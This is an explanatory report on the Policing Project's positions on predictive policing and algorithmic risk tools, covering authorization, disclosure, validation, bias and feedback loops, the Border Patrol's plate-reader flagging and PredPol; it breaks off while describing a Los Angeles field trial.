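# The Policing Project's positions on predictive policing and algorithmic risk tools

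## What are predictive policing tools, and what does the Policing Project say about them?

Predictive policing is the use of data analysis to forecast where crime is likely, or who is likely to commit or suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says in its guide *Predictive policing* that police have wanted such forecasts for well over a century. Software that searches old records for patterns is more recent. By 2020, departments in some of the largest US cities were experimenting with such software, according to the Brennan Center's *Predictive Policing Explained* (2020), and its proponents argued that it forecast crime more accurately than traditional methods did.

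The Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law, wants rules in place before police use software of this kind. Barry Friedman, a law professor there, founded it in 2015 and is still its faculty director. Its stated aim is democratic accountability. In an overview of its work, it contrasts "back-end" accountability (misconduct investigations, prosecutions, court review), which begins only after something has gone wrong, with "front-end" accountability, which gives the public a voice in the rules before police act. The Project works with both police and the communities they serve. According to NYU Law's 2019 profile *Can law enforcement be both tech-driven and just?*, it helped Camden, New Jersey, rewrite its use-of-force policy and started a scheme in Chicago that keeps residents in regular contact with the police department. It has also worked with vendors, and from 2019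 to 2022 it staffed the ethics board that advised Axon, the maker of Tasers and body cameras. Its guidance for lawmakers is in its online *AI Policy Hub*, along with its AI Governance Framework, which it intends as a comprehensive roadmap for governing AI in law enforcement.

### Three kinds of tool

The Policing Project defines predictive policing tools in its October 2024 explainer, *How Policing Agencies Use AI*. Place-based predictive policing uses historical crime data to identify areas prone to crime and the times when crime is likely there. Commanders can use this information to decide where and when to send patrols. The explainer also covers risk-terrain analysis, in which software looks at geographic features that raise the risk of crime. For example, it might mark a block with few recorded burglaries because the block has several vacant buildings near a late-night bar. Analysts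 still need past crime records to work out which features matter, so the method reduces dependence on police data but doesn't eliminate it.

Person-based predictive policing tools produce a list or score of people at risk of committing crimes or becoming victims of them. The Policing Project says the inputs can include a person's risk factors for violence or victimization, and whether the person frequents high-crime places. EFF adds that police have even fed schoolchildren's grades into predictive systems. Police may respond to the results by putting someone under closer surveillance. Likely victims and likely offenders call for very different treatment, since a likely victim might want a warning or some help, while police will probably watch a likely offender. But the same risk factors can put one person in both groups.

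An algorithmic risk assessment is a score, computed from data about a person, that estimates the chance of a future event such as reoffending. Typical inputs are age, past arrests and convictions, and missed court dates. Judges and prison officials are the main users. The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024), a submission from a body of computing researchers, describes the use of such scores in pretrial detention, sentencing, parole and prison classification. The researchers wanted to keep systems with proprietary workings out of all four decisions and to make public the procedure for presenting a score to a judge.

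Officials usually treat these scores as a separate subject from predictive policing. The Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, lists the two as distinct applications in its summary of the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024). A court's score and a police department's list can be calculated in much the same way, but a defendant can at least in principle contest the score before a judge, while someone on a police list may never learn of it. The Project's explainer covers police uses and has no entry for court or prison scores, so its statements about "prediction" apply only to the first two kinds of tool.

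### The benefits it grants and the risks it names

The Project does not dismiss these tools. In the Policing Project's *Public Safety AI* (2024), a companion explainer on benefits, prediction is one of four ways in which AI might help police fight crime, beside identification, tracking and detection. The Project attaches a condition to all four: someone must validate the tool (test that it does what it is meant to do where police will use it) and deal with its risks. It then gives policymakers a list of evidence to ask for:

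- a fall in crime, or in one type of crime
- enforcement that reaches a higher proportion of offenders, or takes fewer officer hours
- more leads, solved cases, successful prosecutions or diversions
- better precision than conventional techniques, so that police burden fewer people who have done nothing

The last item matters most for prediction because it contains the best civil-liberties case for these tools. If a forecast picked out places or people more narrowly than officers' habits and hunches do, the general public would face fewer needless stops. The Project raises this as a question and does not claim that any predictive product has achieved it. Later the same month, the Project wrote in *Six Steps Policymakers Can Take Now for Safer and More Effective AI* (2024) that the AI systems public agencies use remain largely untested in real-world conditions. It described predictive systems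 as ones that "purport to anticipate where crime will occur" and wanted agencies to disclose them in a public inventory.

The Policing Project's *Understanding AI Risk*, also from October 2024, covers four dangers: inaccuracy, loss of privacy, inequity and misuse. Most of its examples concern technology other than predictive policing. The Project illustrates inaccuracy with a school's weapons detector that raised 250 false alarms for every verified hit, and with three wrongful arrests in Detroit after face recognition errors. It illustrates loss of privacy with automated license plate readers, cameras that log passing vehicles, which the Virginia State Police used in 2008 to record people attending political rallies. It illustrates misuse with an officer who tracked his estranged wife through the same kind of system.

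The Policing Project mentions predictive policing by name only in its discussion of inequity. It writes that some systems forecast where crime will occur and so affect where officers patrol. But an area's "high crime" record may result from unjust targeting in the past. If police concentrated on a neighbourhood for years, they will have recorded more offences there than in places they seldom visited, and software trained on those records will send them back. This cycle is usually called a feedback loop, in which predictions direct police activity, the activity produces new records, and the records confirm the predictions.

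The Project says only that predictive systems "can" entrench past inequalities and that the data "might" reflect unjust enforcement, and its explainer gives no case in which a named product did so. The argument is stronger for some kinds of record than for others. Police mostly record drug possession when an officer goes looking for it, so those records closely follow patrols, whereas they record burglary largely because victims call, so the link to past patrols is weaker. The Project does not draw that distinction. In the explainer's next paragraph, it acknowledges that departments often put surveillance technology in Black and brown neighbourhoods because recorded crime is highest there, but argues that disproportionate placement now will lead to disproportionate enforcement later, whatever the motive.

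The explainer does not apply the other three dangers to predictive tools, though readers could reasonably infer some applications from the Project's general account of AI risk. For example, a wrong score can send police to the wrong person, and a corrupt officer could easily misuse a list of likely offenders.

*Police AI Policies*, a model policy that the Project offers to police departments, has a different emphasis. It lists person-based algorithms, along with face recognition and plate readers, as examples of tools that pose a risk to rights or safety, but it doesn't list place-based forecasting. Its scope is still wide enough to include forecasting, since it covers any AI tool that police use to investigate, detect, deter or respond to crime. The policy also requires a sound, nondiscriminatory basis for any decision to target a geographic area "for deployment of an AI system". This plainly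 covers where a department puts its cameras, but it is less clear whether it covers where a department sends officers based on a forecast, which is the decision that matters for place-based prediction.

### The January 2024 comment

The Project's most direct statement on prediction predates the explainers. A 2022 executive order on policing required the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to study face recognition, other biometrics and predictive algorithms, and the departments asked for public comment. The Policing Project (2024) responded on January 17 in a comment signed by Friedman, Max Isaacs and Katie Kinsey.

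The Policing Project first asked the departments to widen their inquiry, which covered only person-based algorithms. Together with the Brennan Center and the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, it urged them to add place-based algorithms because police use these more often and both types raise serious concerns about civil rights, civil liberties and racial justice. The Policing Project also objected to working from a list of products. It preferred the approach in the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) draft guidance of November 2023, which classified federal AI by whether a system could inform a decision with a legal or material impact on someone's rights or safety. Under that draft, predictive algorithms were presumed to need the stricter safeguards.

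In its comment, the Policing Project wrote that technologies such as biometrics and predictive algorithms "simply should not be used without regulatory frameworks in place". It described what such a framework should contain, mostly by endorsing the OMB draft. The government must show that a technology has a concrete benefit before anyone considers its drawbacks. It must do so with quantifiable measures, through tests in real conditions and independent evaluation. It must also keep measuring the benefit after deployment, and stop using the technology if it cannot prove one. The Project expressly named predictive algorithms among the tools that should meet these requirements.

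On transparency, the OMB draft would require agencies to write an impact assessment before deployment, document their tests and list their systems publicly. The Project also wanted agencies to publish a policy for each technology, setting out who may use it and for what, how the agency trains and audits users, and what happens to those who break the rules. It wanted agencies to tell accused people whenever a surveillance technology had played a part in the enforcement action. The Project supported OMB's requirement that agencies consult affected groups, including underserved communities, before acquiring such a system.

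The Project offers little analysis of prediction in the comment. It repeatedly mentions "predictive algorithms", nearly always alongside biometrics, but does not explain how the algorithms go wrong, name a product or cite a study of their accuracy. All the injured people it describes were harmed by other tools. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and Michael Oliver, who then lost his job, because of mistaken face recognition matches. Police in Colorado held a Black family at gunpoint because of a plate reader's error. The Project makes clear what it would demand of a predictive tool, but largely leaves it to the groups it joined to argue that these tools in particular do harm.

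The request for a wider inquiry seems to have had little effect. The report that the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security produced under the order focuses on biometrics, and its best practices mainly cover face recognition.

### Predictions about drivers

Predictive policing tools now make predictions about vehicles as well as places and people. In November 2025, the Associated Press article *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) described a federal programme that does this. Cameras, some hidden in roadside barrels, photograph license plates. Software turns each image into a plate number with a location and builds what the agency calls a "pattern of life" for the vehicle. An algorithm then flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. An agent reviews the flag and may tip off local police, who find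 a traffic violation and pull the driver over. Officers call this a "wall" stop because it walls off the real reason for the stop.

In 2022 Texas sheriff's deputies stopped Alek Schott at the Border Patrol's request after he made an overnight business trip from Houston to a town nearer the border. They held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, again at the Border Patrol's request. The officer found cash but no contraband, and arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. Prosecutors never brought charges. His employer estimates that clearing the driver's name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

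Nobody outside the agency knows how often the flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's car said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These are recollections and an offhand comment, and they imply different success rates. US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, replied that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" governs its plate readers, and declined to discuss operations. Senator Edward Markey wrote to ask for details and warned of unchecked government power, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

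The practice has continued, and it relies on more than travel data. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) writes that stops prompted by an algorithm appear to be growing more common, and cites cases in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an October 2026 analysis by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reports that Customs and Border Protection also runs "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams" that pick people out for unusual financial activity, and that the agency has refused to say how it got the records.

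The Border Patrol's programme doesn't fit neatly into the Policing Project's categories. It infers from a journey that a particular driver may be breaking the law now, rather than mapping risky places or keeping a list of risky people. The Project's 2024 explainer mentions a vendor that mined plate data for driving patterns that might indicate drug trafficking, and classifies the practice as "detection". That label makes little difference to a driver who is stopped. It would also matter little under the Project's January 2024 comment to the Border Patrol's department, which the Project meant to cover plate readers and other AI-powered surveillance as well as prediction. Under the comment's standard, the agency would have to publish its rules, prove the programme's benefit and tell the accused what prompted the stop.

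The Project does not appear to have commented on the programme. Neither the announcements it had posted by late November 2026 nor the press pieces in its *In the Media* section mention it. In February 2026 one of its lawyers, Anita Yandle, argued for state limits on plate readers in The Daily World's *Guardrails needed for automated license plate readers*. She raised federal immigration authorities' access to local data, but not the flagging of drivers by their routes. The closest the Project has come is a December 2022 letter to the White House, which it attached to its January 2024 comment. In the letter, Friedman and Farhang Heydari, then the Project's legal director, expressed "grave concerns" that the Drug Enforcement Administration had no statutory authority for its national network of plate readers. The Border Patrol now draws on that network.

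## Who should decide whether police may use a predictive tool?

The Policing Project applies the same test to predictive tools that Friedman and Heydari applied to the Drug Enforcement Administration's plate readers. It first asks who gave the police permission to use a risk score, and then whether the score is accurate.

### The case for asking legislators first

The Policing Project argues that elected representatives should decide whether police may use technology that affects people's rights, because this is a substantial policy question. Police departments, like health departments and tax offices, are executive agencies and have only the powers that a legislature gives them. In a full text of its AI Governance Framework that predates the December 2025 draft, the Policing Project therefore concludes that states should make any unauthorized use of a Covered AI System unlawful.

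Few people dispute that police are an executive agency. To support the claim that such agencies need legislative authority, the Project cites *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court stopped a single house of Congress from overruling the executive's deportation decisions. A footnote states that executive action "cannot reach beyond the limits of the statute that created it". But *Chadha* concerned the federal government, and states arrange their branches under their own constitutions, so the rule for a city police force has to come from state law. The Policing Project's *SCPIF v SLED Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed in South Carolina, cites such a rule from a 1993 state decision, which held that an agency is "a creature of statute" with only those powers "expressly conferred or necessarily implied". The words "necessarily implied" matter because they let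 a court find permission that no legislator discussed.

The claim that elected representatives should decide is more a matter of political principle. Friedman defended it in *Testimony of Barry Friedman* (2019), given to the New York City Council on a bill about police surveillance technology. He argued that in a democracy the public sets the rules agencies follow, that people cooperate more readily with police whose authority they accept, and that decisions improve when dissenters take part. He would defer to police to a degree because they know more about public safety than legislators do, but he thought any agency focused on its mission can develop tunnel vision if it decides alone.

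Prediction makes the principle more pressing. In *Principles for Just and Rational Policing* (2024), an interview with Harmon, Meares and colleagues, Friedman was asked about the growth of predictive and proactive policing. He replied that police once investigated suspects, and now increasingly investigate people whom nobody suspects of anything. His examples were airport security and sobriety checkpoints, but a crime forecast fits too, since it can direct police attention to a block or a person before any particular crime has happened. A rule that police must have grounds to suspect someone is little help in these cases. The American Law Institute's policing principles, whose drafting Friedman led, instead call for written policies stating the purpose and scope of any such programme.

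Legislators can't vote on every piece of office software, so the Project limits the authorization requirement to certain tools. Its Framework covers AI that a law enforcement agency uses to investigate, prevent or respond to crime or public safety incidents, if the AI has at least one capability on a list. One is "scoring risk or forming predictions about an individual, group, or location". Place-based forecasts therefore need authorization, as lists of people do, though the Project's model policy for departments is less clear on this point. Software that only schedules shifts doesn't need authorization.

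The Framework also defines "use" broadly. A police force uses a system when it accesses data derived from it, even if another public agency or a private company owns the system. A sheriff who stops a driver on a Border Patrol tip might therefore be using the Border Patrol's algorithm and need permission under state law, although the state could not regulate the Border Patrol itself.

### Four routes to approval

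The December 2025 draft of the Policing Project's *AI Governance Framework*, a "beta" version that the Project expects to revise substantially, requires approval of covered systems before deployment. The Project's earlier text sets out four ways of giving approval. To see how they differ, suppose a city police force wants to buy software that scores several thousand residents on their chance of being involved in a shooting.

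The state legislature could pass a statute authorizing person-based scores for every police force in the state, perhaps only to offer help to likely victims. A city's police could then use them without a council vote, though the council could add restrictions consistent with state law. If the legislature prohibited person-based scoring, no city could permit it.

**Local ordinance.** Where the state has not acted, the city council could decide. Its members would answer directly to the residents whom the software would score. Their vote would cover only that city, and a neighbouring force would need its own authorization to look up the scores. *Oconee County becomes SC's first to ban ALPR cameras* (Morgan, 2026) reports a local decision about plate readers, in which the South Carolina county's council voted in September to stop funding its cameras and to ban them from county property.

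The legislature could authorize "predictive technologies" in general and let a state regulator, the Public Safety AI Authority, choose among them. The Project gives person-based predictive policing as an example of a tool the regulator might rule on. An existing office, such as the state attorney general's, could serve as the Authority. If the state created a new body instead, its members would include the attorney general, the head of the state police, the public defender and the state's chief technology officer, or their designees, along with members of civil rights and civil liberties organizations. It would act by majority vote. The city's police would have to persuade the regulator that the expected benefits of scoring residents justified the risks, and the city council might never vote on the tool.

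**The police agency itself.** The legislature could authorize the same general category and let each police force choose its tools. The city's police chief would then decide whether to buy the scores. The Project offers states the option of making the chief announce the plan and invite comments first.

### When police approve their own tool

The last of these routes, which the Project calls agency "self-authorization", fits badly with the Project's own argument. Legislators might vote for "predictive technologies" with burglary maps in mind, and a police chief could then rely on that vote to start scoring people. The department would have statutory authority, but the police would have decided the substantial policy question themselves.

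Friedman's 2019 testimony contains the best defence of this arrangement. He described two legitimate ways to govern an agency. Legislators can write the rules themselves, or they can set a general direction and let the agency work out the details through public notice and comment. The second method suits technical subjects that change quickly, and much of American government relies on it. But Friedman thought the agency must explain its choices in public, especially when it rejects public comments. His first criticism of the New York bill was that it would require the police to consider comments but not to answer them. The Framework allows the same fault, because it makes a substantive reply to public comments only one of several options.

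Public comment also takes a lot of work. Friedman recalled that when the New York Police Department, with the Project's help, consulted the public on its body camera policy, it received about 30,000 survey responses and comments from about 50 organizations, and published a response. Many advocates disliked parts of the resulting policy. So did Friedman, who still thought the process valuable but "far too exhausting to occur regularly". A department that buys several AI products a year could hardly consult on that scale for each one.

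Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute about license plate readers in South Carolina, Bondank-Harmon and Cavedon (2026) argue more bluntly in *SC Public Interest Foundation v. State Law Enforcement Division* that abuse is only a matter of time when an agency writes its own rules, audits itself and answers to no independent authority. The Framework partly meets their objection. The police would choose the tool, but the state regulator could investigate complaints and suspend a department's use of it, and outsiders would audit that use.

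Much would then depend on how narrowly the legislature wrote its authorization. A statute that allowed "forecasts of where burglaries will occur" would leave few policy decisions to a police chief, while one that allowed "predictive technologies" would leave the chief nearly all of them. For residents on the scoring list, the broader statute would be little different from having no authorization requirement.

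### Does a general grant of police power already cover it?

Police can reply that they already have permission. New York City's charter gives its police department the power and duty to "preserve the public peace, prevent crime, detect and arrest offenders". Forecasting is a way to prevent crime, and legislatures don't usually list every method an agency may use. Friedman quoted the charter provision to show how little direction police receive, and did not say that the department lacked authority to buy technology. If police lack only direction, a council can add rules, but if they lack authority, they have to stop using the tool.

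The Project has made the stronger claim in court. It represents the plaintiffs in a suit against the South Carolina State Law Enforcement Division (SLED), who argue that SLED could not create its statewide database of plate-reader photographs without authorization from the legislature. They do not ask the court to decide whether such a database is wise. The Policing Project's *SCPIF V. SLED* reports that the database takes in more than 100 million photographs a year and that at least 70 agencies can search it. The Project's *South Carolinians ask state court to strike down unauthorized mass surveillance program* (2025) adds that SLED held over 431 million sightings and kept them for three years, although 99.8% had no known connection to crime when SLED stored them. SLED maintains that the database serves only its public safety mission, according to Courthouse News.

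They filed the case in April 2023, after the state Supreme Court had declined to hear it directly. *South Carolina Public Interest Foundation v. South Carolina State Law Enforcement* (Napora, 2025) also describes their two fallback arguments. They argued that if the legislature had given SLED this much discretion, it had unconstitutionally delegated its lawmaking power. They also argued that SLED had skipped the public notice and comment that state law requires.

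In May 2025 the trial judge ruled for SLED, finding that existing state laws implicitly authorize the programme. The plaintiffs filed their appeal on May 1, 2026. According to the Policing Project's *South Carolinians Ask State Appeals Court to Reinstate Automated License Plate Reader Lawsuit* (2026), they argue that those laws let SLED collect information about crimes and people connected to crimes, but not about everyone else who drives. The Policing Project's *Recent Announcements* list no decision on the appeal. They mention a similar case in Oregon, where pipeline protesters want an appeals court to revive their suit over the state's unauthorized use of an intelligence-sharing centre to investigate residents.

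The South Carolina ruling comes from one trial judge and concerns cameras, but police could easily use its reasoning to defend a predictive tool. If a power to gather crime information implies a power to photograph every passing car, it probably also implies a power to run arrest records through a formula. Even if the plaintiffs win on appeal, the ruling might do little for the residents in the scoring example. The plaintiffs distinguish people connected to crimes from everyone else, and they accept that SLED may collect the kind of record used in a score built from arrests and victim reports. Their argument would be stronger against a tool that also used school grades or commercial data.

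South Carolina's legislators may decide this themselves for license plate readers. A bill in the South Carolina General Assembly (2025) would require officers to check a plate by eye before a stop and to record a law enforcement purpose for every search of the data.

Whether police need authorization to use a tool is a separate question from whether they need a warrant. Federal judges disagree about whether plate-reader searches require warrants, according to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. In October 2026 a judge in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a search that had returned a month of one car's movements. The next month a judge in Alabama found the Oklahoma judge's reasoning unpersuasive and admitted similar evidence. Neither ruling is likely to be much help in challenging a forecast built from a department's own crime records, since the police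 already hold those records and may not have to search anything. The argument for requiring authorization therefore matters more for predictive tools than for cameras.

### What the public and the accused would learn

Voters can't hold anyone responsible for a tool they have never heard of. The ten provisions in *Police AI Policies* would have a department publish a yearly inventory of its AI systems, listing each one's vendor, functions, data and authorized purposes. The Policing Project's *Police Disclosure of AI*, a model statute, would legally require an inventory and a public policy for AI that aids criminal investigations. It would also require officers to record their use of AI in police reports, so that prosecutors could tell the defence. The Framework adds a baseline policy, written by the state regulator, that every agency using covered systems would have to adopt and publish.

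The ten provisions call for a note in the case file only when an investigation leads to a prosecution. The Policing Project's Framework goes further and would require police to tell everyone they arrest about any covered system used in the investigation, even if prosecutors never bring charges. Its notes expressly mention tools that "predict criminality". A man whom officers watched because of his shooting score would therefore learn about the score if they arrested him, but not if they only watched him.

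A defendant who knows about a score may still be unable to check it. The Framework's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. A judge used a COMPAS score in denying Eric Loomis probation. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not test the score's accuracy because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The Project proposes that vendors give defence lawyers the source code, training data and other relevant material under a protective order, which limits who may see it and how they may use it. It cites a Virginia court that ordered this in 2020 for software that interprets DNA samples.

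The Project does not mention that Loomis lost. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. The loss supports the Project's argument for legislation, since the court did not give Loomis the access he wanted. But he might not have gotten it under the Framework either, because the Framework covers AI that law enforcement agencies use to deal with crime, and a sentencing judge is not a law enforcement agency.

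The Framework's sample wording has another weakness for predictive tools. It gives the defence access to source code when the code is relevant to whether a court should admit evidence. Police mostly use predictions to decide whom to watch or where to patrol, and prosecutors have little reason to offer them as evidence, so a defendant could struggle to meet this test. A state would help such a defendant more by writing into law the Framework's general principle that vendors should disclose whatever would meaningfully assist the defence.

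### Where the law stands in 2026

The Policing Project has no model statute specifically on predictive policing. Its *Policing Technology Model Statutes and Legislative Resources* include a statute on plate readers and checklists for face recognition laws. A predictive tool would have to come under one of its two general models, the Authorized Police Technology Act or a longer version that also covers police databases. Both build on an American Civil Liberties Union model bill under which city councils approve surveillance technology. In 2019 Friedman counted 13 jurisdictions with such laws, including Seattle, Oakland and Nashville.

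A department could comply fully with the newer model statute on AI disclosure while using a scoring tool that no elected body had approved. The statute also covers only AI that aids criminal investigations or helps write reports, so it might not apply to forecasts used only to decide where to send patrols. A legislator who wanted a bill to explicitly require approval for predictive tools would have to draft it from the Framework.

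The federal government is also pressing states not to regulate AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for federal law to override, or preempt, certain state AI laws and set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The White House followed it in March 2026 with recommendations to Congress. The Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* argues that neither threatens state rules on police AI. The order's legislative recommendations may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on "State government procurement and use of AI", and the March document would leave states free to regulate their own use of AI in services "like law enforcement".

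The March wording is very clear about police. The passage the Project quotes from the order is narrower than the Project suggests, because it limits what the administration may recommend to Congress and does not mention the task force's lawsuits. But the order could not cancel a state law in any case. Bains, Chohlas-Wood and Kinsey (2026), in *States can—and should—regulate AI in criminal justice*, a Brookings article co-written by the Project's chief of staff, stress that a president alone cannot override state statutes. They call state legislatures the natural bodies to regulate AI in criminal justice. They expect lawsuits against state AI laws to fail because most such laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike.

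Bains and colleagues are more worried about state rules for the companies that build these tools, which the order's exception for government use does not clearly protect. Most of the Framework's approval rules govern police departments and what they buy, so the exception should protect them. The duty to hand over source code is more at risk because it falls directly on the vendor.

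## What must be shown about a tool before and during its use?

Under the AI Governance Framework, police would need evidence as well as permission to use a tool. The Policing Project's *Responsible Use of Policing Tech* starts with whether a technology would benefit society, then turns to whether its harms can be reduced or removed. Some harms, such as constitutional violations, rule a tool out whatever its benefits. The December 2025 draft of the Framework would have police and the state regulator assess each tool together, and the Project's earlier full text sets out the steps.

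### What a department would have to demonstrate

Under the Policing Project's earlier text, a police department that wanted software to forecast burglaries would first write down the software's purpose, when and where officers will use the forecasts, which decisions the forecasts will support, and which uses are off limits. Deterring burglars and finding people to stop are different purposes that need different tests of success, even if officers use the same map for both.

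The department would then have to show that the software is fit for that purpose. At a minimum, the software would have to do as well on widely accepted measures as the current "state of the art" gives reason to expect. The department would describe the expected benefits, ideally with data such as crime statistics or calls for service. It would also list the drawbacks, including expense, training and the risks of discrimination, increased criminalization and loss of privacy or public trust, and explain how it would reduce the serious ones. The regulator, or the department if it decides for itself, could approve the tool only if the benefits justified the risks. Even a very useful tool might not be approved if the department could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination. Tools already in use would need the same assessment within a year.

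Much of this evidence would come from the department and the vendor. Vendors would have to supply results from tests under realistic conditions, showing the tool's accuracy for each demographic group in the area. The Project also wants legislatures to fund independent research, but its text does not require an independent test for approval.

In a December comment on the OMB draft, the Policing Project (2023) welcomed such a condition and argued that independent evaluation in real conditions would give the public data instead of anecdotes. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) also calls for "rigorous, independent validation" rather than reliance on vendors' claims, particularly where an error could lead to wrongful detention. The Framework would be stronger with that requirement, since a vendor wants to sell its product and a department that has chosen one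 wants to use it.

### Why there is no pass mark

The Framework sets no minimum accuracy score. In its notes, the Policing Project explains that how to measure these systems' performance is an open problem, that experts have no agreed definition even of "accuracy", and that the right measure depends on the tool. For example, an evaluator of crime forecasts could measure what share of burglaries happened inside the areas the software flagged, or what share of the flagged areas had a burglary. Flagging more areas will usually raise the first figure and lower the second.

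The regulator would therefore have to decide which figure matters and how high it must be. The phrase "state of the art" helps little, because a weak product performs as expected if every forecasting product is weak. The Project also does not say how to weigh, say, ten fewer burglaries against several hundred extra stops. It requires only that the approving body's decision be transparent and explainable.

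Its rules on human oversight contain a stricter test. Where such oversight is neither practicable nor useful, a system would have to meet an "exceptionally high performance threshold" chosen by the regulator. An officer can check a plate reader's alert by looking at the plate, but nobody can check a crime forecast in advance, so a regulator could apply the threshold to forecasting tools. The text also permits the regulator to avoid the threshold by treating routine monitoring of the software's results as sufficient oversight. That choice might decide whether any forecasting tool could win approval.

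### Waivers and the duty to stop

A department could ask to skip parts of the assessment in limited circumstances, such as when the tool closely resembles an approved one in design, purpose and conditions of use. It could also ask when the assessment itself would endanger rights or safety, or would be an "insurmountable impediment" to critical police operations.

The word "insurmountable" comes from the December 2023 comment. The federal draft would have allowed waivers for any "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, and the Policing Project objected that police tend to think everything they do is critical and any safeguard is unacceptable. It also wanted a second office to review waivers for all but low-risk police uses, and it wanted waivers to require a finding that the risks of skipping a requirement did not outweigh the benefits. The Framework would make waivers public but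 leaves the other two conditions to the legislature or the regulator.

After approval, the department would log each use of the tool and its outcome, and periodically review whether the benefits and costs had changed. If monitoring showed that the benefits did not justify the costs, the regulator would have to make the department stop using any tool that the regulator or the department had approved. The Policing Project's text creates no such duty for tools that a legislature or city council approved.

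In its January 2024 comment, the Project wanted agencies to give up any technology whose benefit they could not prove. Under the Framework's wording, agencies would have to stop using a tool only if monitoring showed that it was not worth its costs, so inconclusive results would not be enough. Crime in a small area varies a lot from week to week, so a department could use a forecasting tool for years without clear evidence either way.

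### Bias in the inputs and in the results

The Framework would stop police from buying a system that uses a protected characteristic as a factor, unless this is necessary for a non-discriminatory purpose. Face recognition, for example, has to analyse facial features to be accurate across groups. The rule also covers proxies, such as a head covering that stands in for religion. Legislators or the regulator would carefully define the protected characteristics. The Policing Project suggests that age may be a proper factor in scoring the risk of reoffending, but that race is not.

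These input rules would barely affect most place-based tools. PredPol, once among the best-known crime forecasting products, used only the type, date, time and place of past crimes. In a segregated city, an address reveals a good deal about its residents' race, but a map of likely crime can't leave out location. The Project does not address whether location can count as a proxy.

The Project's other rules would require vendors to address racial and other disparities in a system's performance, including feedback loops, before police could buy it. Vendors might have to keep records of their training data, change the model or submit to an audit in which testers vary the inputs and compare the outputs. The Project sets no limit on how large a remaining disparity may be.

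PredPol's history shows why a limit would matter. In 2018 a team led by one of its founders estimated that, if Indianapolis had used the software, Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The team found a way to narrow the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company's chief executive told the news site The Markup that PredPol had not adopted the change because doing so would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". A regulator would have to decide whether patrols mainly protect residents or burden them, and neighbors may disagree about that.

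The Framework would also require a sound factual basis, such as a higher crime rate, for using a system in one area rather than across the whole city. Agencies would publish the general locations of their systems. Since forecasting software has no physical location, the Policing Project proposes that agencies disclose where enforcement patterns have changed in response to it. This would tell residents much more than a notice that the department owns the software. But a department can only disclose such changes if it records when officers went somewhere because of a forecast. When The Markup asked PredPol's customers for such records, nearly all refused, and many said they could no longer access the data.

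### A feedback loop in numbers

A hypothetical city shows how a feedback loop can distort the factual basis for a patrol. Districts A and B have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 records in A and 40 in B. Residents report 30 crimes a month in each district. The department has one patrol, always sends it where records are higher, and the patrol finds 20 further offences a month. B has just as many unreported offences, but no officer is there to find them. After 12 months, the totals depend on which new records the software counts:

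| New records counted | District A | District B | A's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Residents' reports and patrol finds | 660 | 400 | 62% |
| Patrol finds only | 300 | 40 | 88% |
| Residents' reports only | 420 | 400 | 51% |

These differences are why the Policing Project writes that data on reported crimes may be more reliable than data from proactive enforcement. But crime reports also have gaps. A federal study in 2019 found that only 41% of victims of violent crime reported it to the police, and white victims were less likely to report than Black or Hispanic victims.

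Better data alone would not help the residents of A, because the patrol still goes there every month in all three cases. With reports only, A's lead never grows beyond the original 20 records, but the rule sends the patrol to whichever district is ahead, even if its lead is small. A department could fix this by dividing patrol time in proportion to the records, which would give A about 51% of it. It could also discard records more than a year old, which would erase A's head start.

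The example assumes that patrols find crime but do not prevent it. If the patrol prevented two reported crimes a month in A, and the software counted only reports, the districts would have equal counts after ten months. The strength of a feedback loop therefore depends partly on whether patrols deter crime. This is also the first thing the Policing Project tells policymakers to ask about a crime-fighting tool.

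### PredPol: did the patrols reduce crime?

Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed PredPol from a model of earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011. The model divided a city into squares and estimated a rate of crime, λ, for each square n at time t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, which the model estimated from a year of records. Each earlier crime in the square, at time tᵢ, temporarily raises λ. The parameter θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that one crime triggers, and ω sets how quickly that increase fades. The software ranked the squares by λ and flagged the top 20 for patrol. Both parts of the formula depend on recorded crime, and the model did not account for how patrols affect those records.

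Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, reported a test in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day the software and a human crime analyst separately chose squares 150 metres wide, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. Over 510 division-days between 2011 and 2013, the researchers counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which victims often report themselves.

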